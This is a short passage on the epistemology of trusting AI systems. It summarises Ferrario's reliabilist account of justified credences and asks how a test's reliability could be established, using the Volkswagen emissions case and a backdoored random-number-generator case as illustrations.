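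Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, applies reliabilism to people's judgements about a system. On this approach, a user's *credence*, a belief held with a certain degree of confidence, is justified if the user arrived at it by a reliable method of assessment. Ferrario treats trustworthiness as a property that can change over time and distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from how trustworthy it seems to people. The two differed for Volkswagen's customers, who had an official test result to rely on, and for Juniper's customers when someone replaced Q.

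This approach judges the frequency check by how often the programs that pass it behave well in use. If 90 of 100 programs that passed behaved well, passing would be a reason for about 90% confidence in the next program, provided that it resembles the others. But somebody must first find out, by a different method, how those 100 programs behaved. Patients' later health can show whether a diagnostic program was right, but outsiders may never learn whether a random number generator behaved well if its designer may know a secret relation between its constants.
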